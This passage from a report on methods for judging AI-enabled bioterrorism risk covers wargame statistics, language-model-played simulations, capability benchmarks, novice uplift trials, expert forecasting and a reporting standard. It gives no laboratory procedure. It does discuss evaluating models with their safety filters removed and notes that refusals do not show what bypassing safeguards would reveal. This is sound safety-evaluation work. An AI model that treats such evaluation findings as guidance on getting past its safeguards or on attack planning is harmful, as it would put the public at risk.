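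Repeated runs make it easier to tell whether a response is common or happened by chance in one group. An article published by CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, similarly suggests that several games with the same rules might show how different factors are related, but notes that large games are hard to repeat. To show with 95% confidence that a response occurs less than 5% of the time, organisers would need 59 runs in which it never occurred. With 12 people meeting for two hours each time, that would take about 1,400 hours of participants' time, roughly what RAND spent on all nine of its scenarios in the year that Girven describes. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations, so running many short sessions is feasible, but repeating an annual meeting of senior leaders in Munich that often would not be. If organisers change the scenario between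 runs, even to fix a confusing briefing, they have to start the count again.

Comparing the Maravel scenario with its version without AI would take many groups, randomly assigned to one or the other. Suppose four of five groups with the AI version recommended closing laboratories, and one of five without it did. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if AI had no effect on the recommendations. If the true rates were 60% with AI and 30% without, the organisers would need about 42 groups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

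Combining this comparison with private ratings would require fewer participants. Before any discussion, the organisers would randomly give each participant one written version of the scenario and ask for a recommendation. The answers would then be close to independent, so about 42 people per version, or 84 in total, would be enough. Tversky and Kahneman compared their forecasters' answers in much the same way. The organisers would learn how the AI part of the scenario affects individuals' advice, but not how a committee would respond or whether AI really helps attackers.

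Organisers can reduce circularity by writing down, before the workshop, what would count as a negative result. For example, they could commit to reporting that participants found little use for the AI tool if fewer than two of the six groups playing attackers choose to acquire it. They may then have to publish a result that disappoints them or their funder. A rule written in advance also can't cover unexpected ideas, so the report should label those as suggestions for further study.

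A negative result is useful only if the test could have detected a real effect. RAND researchers (2024) tested older language models and reported that they added little to what attackers could find on the internet, but still wanted to make future tests more sensitive by using more models and more people. In a workshop, groups may reject an AI tool because nobody in the group understands what it can do, so each group should include someone who knows the technology well.

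Independent notetakers reduce the risk that organisers will hear what they expected to hear. Two people who didn't design the exercise and don't know the organisers' expectations could separately record what each group recommended. If their notes often disagree, they aren't reliable enough for counting recommendations. Using two notetakers roughly doubles the cost of notetaking, and outsiders may misunderstand technical remarks or make participants more guarded.

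*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working paper for professional wargamers, recommends that an independent board review a game's assumptions, scenario, play and analysis. It also advises against letting sponsors play the home side or judge the outcome. The NTI exercise had no opposing teams or judge, so only part of this advice applies. But NTI's chief executive co-chaired the meeting and its former president was one of the 14 participants, so a reader may reasonably want an outsider's view of how the organisers summarised the discussion. The working paper also says that a game's design should fit the sponsor's preconceptions as far as possible, but that these should not determine its objectives or results. This may keep the sponsor listening, but it is risky when the game is meant to test one of those preconceptions.

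### Language models as players

Language models could make exercises much quicker to repeat. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a program called Snow Globe, in which language models play the participants and a moderator, who combines the players' plans into an account of what happens next. In one test, the program completed a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. At that speed, 59 runs would take less than an hour.

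Hogan and Brennen also simulated a dispute over a province between two invented countries, running it 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities, but think that repeated simulations can show how policies or personalities affect outcomes. An earlier study, which used a game with fixed options, found that language models didn't take enough account of players' backgrounds.

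The experiment shows that the models responded to their instructions. But each hawk was instructed to pursue its goal even if this meant starting a war, so it isn't surprising that hawks started more wars, and using this as evidence about real leaders would be circular. The difference between one conflict and four is weak evidence even about the model, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the true rates were equal.

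More runs can solve this statistical problem, but they can't make up for having the same model play every role. Running it 1,000 times is more like interviewing one person 1,000 times than interviewing 1,000 officials. If the model wrongly portrays health ministries as sharing information quickly, the error may recur in every run. Using several companies' models would help, though those models may share errors from training on similar text.

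The moderator also has to invent events. Hogan and Brennen consider this essential to an open-ended game and describe the creativity it requires as a form of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. An invented protest is acceptable, but an invented legal power or successful laboratory experiment is not if the organisers then treat it as a finding. A model playing an attacker could also write hazardous details, or refuse to play because of its safeguards, and the organisers would learn nothing from that refusal about what a human attacker would choose.

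Models have become much more capable since 2024, and newer ones would probably play more convincingly. Researchers could test whether they also play more accurately by giving them scenarios that human groups have already completed and comparing the decisions. RAND's many sessions would be a good source, as long as the models hadn't seen the published reports. Even close agreement would only show that the models can imitate the kinds of people who attended.

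Some researchers would not count such a simulation as a wargame. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, included human players in her definition, along with rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Simulated players can still help organisers prepare for human ones. An organiser could run a draft scenario 50 times to find ambiguous questions and missing facts, then fix them before a minister spends two hours on the exercise.

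## Which questions need a different kind of test?

On the Maravel scenario card, AI systems cut the attackers' planning time from ten months to six. Workshop participants can't determine through discussion whether that reduction is realistic, because it depends on the AI systems' knowledge and how well people can use it. Researchers have better methods for studying both, and for estimating how likely an attack is.

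| Question | Method | What researchers get | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an AI model know? | Benchmarks and probing by experts | Scores, and examples of good and bad answers | Whether a person could use the knowledge |
| Does the model help people? | Controlled trials | The difference in success between people with and without AI | Whether anyone would try, and how much later models help |
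| How likely is an attack? | Structured forecasting | Individual probabilities and the spread between them | Whether the forecasters are right |
| How would institutions respond? | Tabletop-style workshops | Decisions, disagreements, and missing powers or plans | Whether the assumed attack is realistic |

### What a model knows

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can give the same benchmark to every new model within days. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models, including the company's own, Beam. One benchmark in the report has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. All 13 models scored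 higher than 31%, and Beam scored highest, at 61%.

Experts can also probe a model in conversation. A virologist can follow up on a vague answer, or notice that a confident answer would fail in practice. The findings are harder to compare between models because they depend on who asks the questions.

With either method, researchers have to assess a model's knowledge separately from its refusals. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what someone could learn from the model by bypassing it. High scores also don't show that beginners would benefit, since they may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

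### Whether it helps people

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

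Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference is no evidence that AI made people worse, and because so few people succeeded in either group, it is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

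The results for partial progress were somewhat different. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. On one core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and another trial is needed to confirm the result.

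Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. These results are a good reason to distrust workshop participants' guesses about how useful AI would be, particularly if they haven't tried it for the work in question.

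The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, helped pay for the trial. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design.

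The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was much smaller. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with common bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

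The pilot revealed more about how people and AI work together. In early sessions, an AI assistant that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers concluded that watching where people go wrong is at least as valuable as counting successes, and that such trials will rarely be large enough for conventional statistical tests.

Reflection AI tested planning instead of laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, using only an AI model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. A specialist marked each plan against 14 criteria. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

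The exercise shows that a model can do well on a knowledge benchmark without being useful, since the model that came first on the pathogen benchmark didn't help nine of its ten users score any points. However, Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The exercise can't support this, because every participant had an AI model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. The result also depends heavily on how to treat the one person who scored 56. With one such score among ten users, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who would do that well runs from under 1% to about 45%. A threat assessment needs to take that person seriously, since one capable attacker may be enough.

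### Why older results don't settle the matter

Most of the models in the Cambridge trial date from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks, and the Los Alamos volunteers used an even older model. Hong and colleagues note that newer models trained for biology make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. People are also getting more practice with AI, and future systems may control automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

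Newer models score higher on benchmarks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they help much more. The mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on several benchmarks, yet novices gained little from them. The trial is good evidence that large uplift for complete beginners was unlikely in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how much today's models help beginners, or how much any model helps people with laboratory training.

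### How likely an attack is

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that forecasters of cyberattacks can consult decades of recorded incidents, but estimates for biological attacks have to rely on judgement. In structured forecasting, each person gives a probability for a precisely defined event, and the organisers combine the answers by a stated rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts also made conditional forecasts, which start from an assumption:

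- If AI could match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%.
- If AI companies also kept their models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, it fell back to 0.4%.

The last forecast depends on a condition that doesn't currently hold, since companies such as Reflection AI release their models for anyone to download.

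Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, soon after the survey. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk was then about 1.5%. But when the institute questioned another panel later that year, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels and the exact definitions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The forecasters may also have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed, or may not have updated their estimates. When people make a conditional forecast, they predict what they would believe if the condition were met, and they may not believe it when that happens.

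In that later panel, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the Cambridge trial before seeing them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

| | Completed the core tasks with the internet | Completed them with AI and the internet |
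|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the least accurate predictions of the result. This conflicts with the view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop on estimating AI risks, that specialists give the most valid judgements and forecasters are a partial substitute. The groups were small, and a single trial can't settle the dispute. Still, the finding should worry organisers who ask virologists how far a beginner would get, because specialists may find it hard to remember what beginners don't know.

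### Individual estimates and group consensus

Workshops usually report what a group agreed on, while forecasters start by answering alone. This matters because individual answers can differ widely. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. If the same people had met to agree on a statement, they might have settled on "unlikely but serious" because almost all of them could have accepted it.

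The rule for combining the answers matters too. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 1.3%, mostly because of the 5% answer. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected losses, while one who suspects that the highest answer is a careless guess may prefer the median. Officials need the individual answers to make this choice, not just a consensus statement.

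Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers were much closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus. That may be right, but because the forecasters saw the results and the predictions together, some may have moved towards the group to avoid being outliers rather than because they learned from the trial.

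*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends that, to reduce overconfidence, each expert give a best guess, a range, and a level of confidence in that range. Workshop organisers could collect private ratings in this format. To separate the effect of new evidence from that of social pressure, they could show half of the participants only the evidence, and the other half the evidence and everyone's answers. If only the second group's ratings converged, the cause would more likely be other people's opinions than the evidence.

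### Should evaluations test capabilities or scenarios?

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations should test general capabilities, not particular pathogens or threat scenarios. Its co-authors include Thomas Inglesby, who helped design Dark Winter. Biosecurity rules have long relied on lists of dangerous organisms, but modern biotechnology lets people combine parts of different organisms, so a threat may not match anything on a list. A list can also give officials a false sense of security. The paper cites a National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. If the panel is right, a company that tests its model against one imagined attack may miss the capability that matters in another.

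Judging the consequences of a capability requires some idea of who would use it and how. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that researchers need both a sound threat model, meaning an account of how AI could lead to harm, and a reliable way of testing it. It finds that existing studies were often speculative or had weak methods.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* illustrates the missing step with a hypothetical case in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and a separate study finds that AI also helps significantly with planning an attack. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

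A capability test alone could not produce that estimate. A ten-point increase would add 0.1 capable attackers per decade if one such person in a decade wanted to cause an epidemic, and five if 50 did. The estimate also implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic, so a higher or lower toll would change the total. The report used historical cases and expert judgement to fill such gaps, and describes the uncertainty as high.

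Pannu and colleagues' proposal also requires a judgement about consequences. They want developers to start with the capabilities that could lead to pandemics, and identifying those takes at least a rough scenario. But their objection to narrow scenarios is still good, because a developer can measure a capability without choosing a pathogen and then see what the result would mean for several different attackers.

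The separation can't be complete for trials with human participants. The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift has no clear meaning until someone specifies the attacker's skills, aims and resources. A lone amateur with poor equipment needs different help from a trained team with a good laboratory. Researchers therefore have to choose a kind of attacker before they recruit participants, even if they don't specify the pathogen.

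### Using one method's results in another

Scenario writers can take their assumptions from trials. The Maravel card assumes that AI gives no help in the laboratory, and the Cambridge trial is a reason to test that assumption. At 5% per attempt, the attackers' four attempts gave them about a 19% chance of success. If AI multiplied the chance per attempt by 1.4, the total would be 25%. If the multiplier were 2.6, the top of the trial's range, the total would be 43%. These figures go beyond the evidence, because the trial studied novices on separate tasks and two of Maravel's attackers have laboratory training. But the organisers could give different groups the low, middle and high versions and see whether the officials' decisions differ. If they don't, the ministry can act without waiting for a more precise trial.

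Forecasters can estimate how much a trial result should matter. Parry and colleagues asked what the outbreak risk would be if a repeat of the trial produced various results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of novices who succeed)

On this reading, about two-thirds of the 0.3% risk does not depend on how well novices perform. That makes sense, because the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers. The estimate comes from a line through only three medians, but it suggests that a trial with trained participants could be at least as informative as another with novices.

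Workshops can also help researchers choose the next trial. In RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, participants' advice depended on whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer". A trial could compare trained and untrained people, with and without AI. The results would support "force multiplier" if AI mainly helped the trained people, and "game changer" if many untrained people succeeded only with AI. If a workshop's participants disagreed mostly about one stage of an attack, researchers could measure AI's effect on a harmless task that requires the same skill.

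Trials take months to plan and run, so researchers can't repeat a large one for every new model. The Los Alamos researchers propose running a few big trials, finding exactly where AI helped or misled people, and turning those moments into benchmarks for later models. Such a benchmark would indicate practical help better than a test of knowledge alone, though someone would still have to check from time to time that good scores corresponded to success in the laboratory.

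### What a workshop report should disclose

AI companies have had similar problems with reporting their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmark results when they release a model. Its authors consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. Workshop organisers could adapt much of the standard, although it isn't meant for workshops.

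| What STREAM asks developers to report | What workshop organisers could report |
|---|---|
| The threat that the test concerns, and which results would rule it in or out | The assumed attackers and AI help, and which outcome would have counted against the premise |
| An example question and answer | The text of one move, with the facilitator's questions |
| Who graded the answers, and how often graders agreed | Who recorded the recommendations, and how often notetakers agreed |
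| The exact model version and active safeguards | The AI abilities the scenario assumed, their date, and the evidence for them |
| Typical results, uncertainty and the number of runs | How many groups took part, how many made each recommendation, and any changes between runs |
| Human performance for comparison | What groups decided in a version without AI, or why there wasn't one |
| Expected performance in the near future | Which developments would make the findings out of date |
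| Notable disagreements about the results | The main objections, and what kind of expert raised each one |

The line about AI abilities is especially useful because scenarios become outdated quickly. If a report specifies only "advanced AI", someone reading it two years later can't tell whether real systems have surpassed the ones in the scenario.

Some of these details could be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Workshop organisers could ask the same kind of body to confirm that specialists had checked the workshop's assumptions about AI help against current trials.

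STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a weak workshop could meet every line of the table. But full reporting makes weaknesses easier to find, as it did with Reflection AI's planning exercise.
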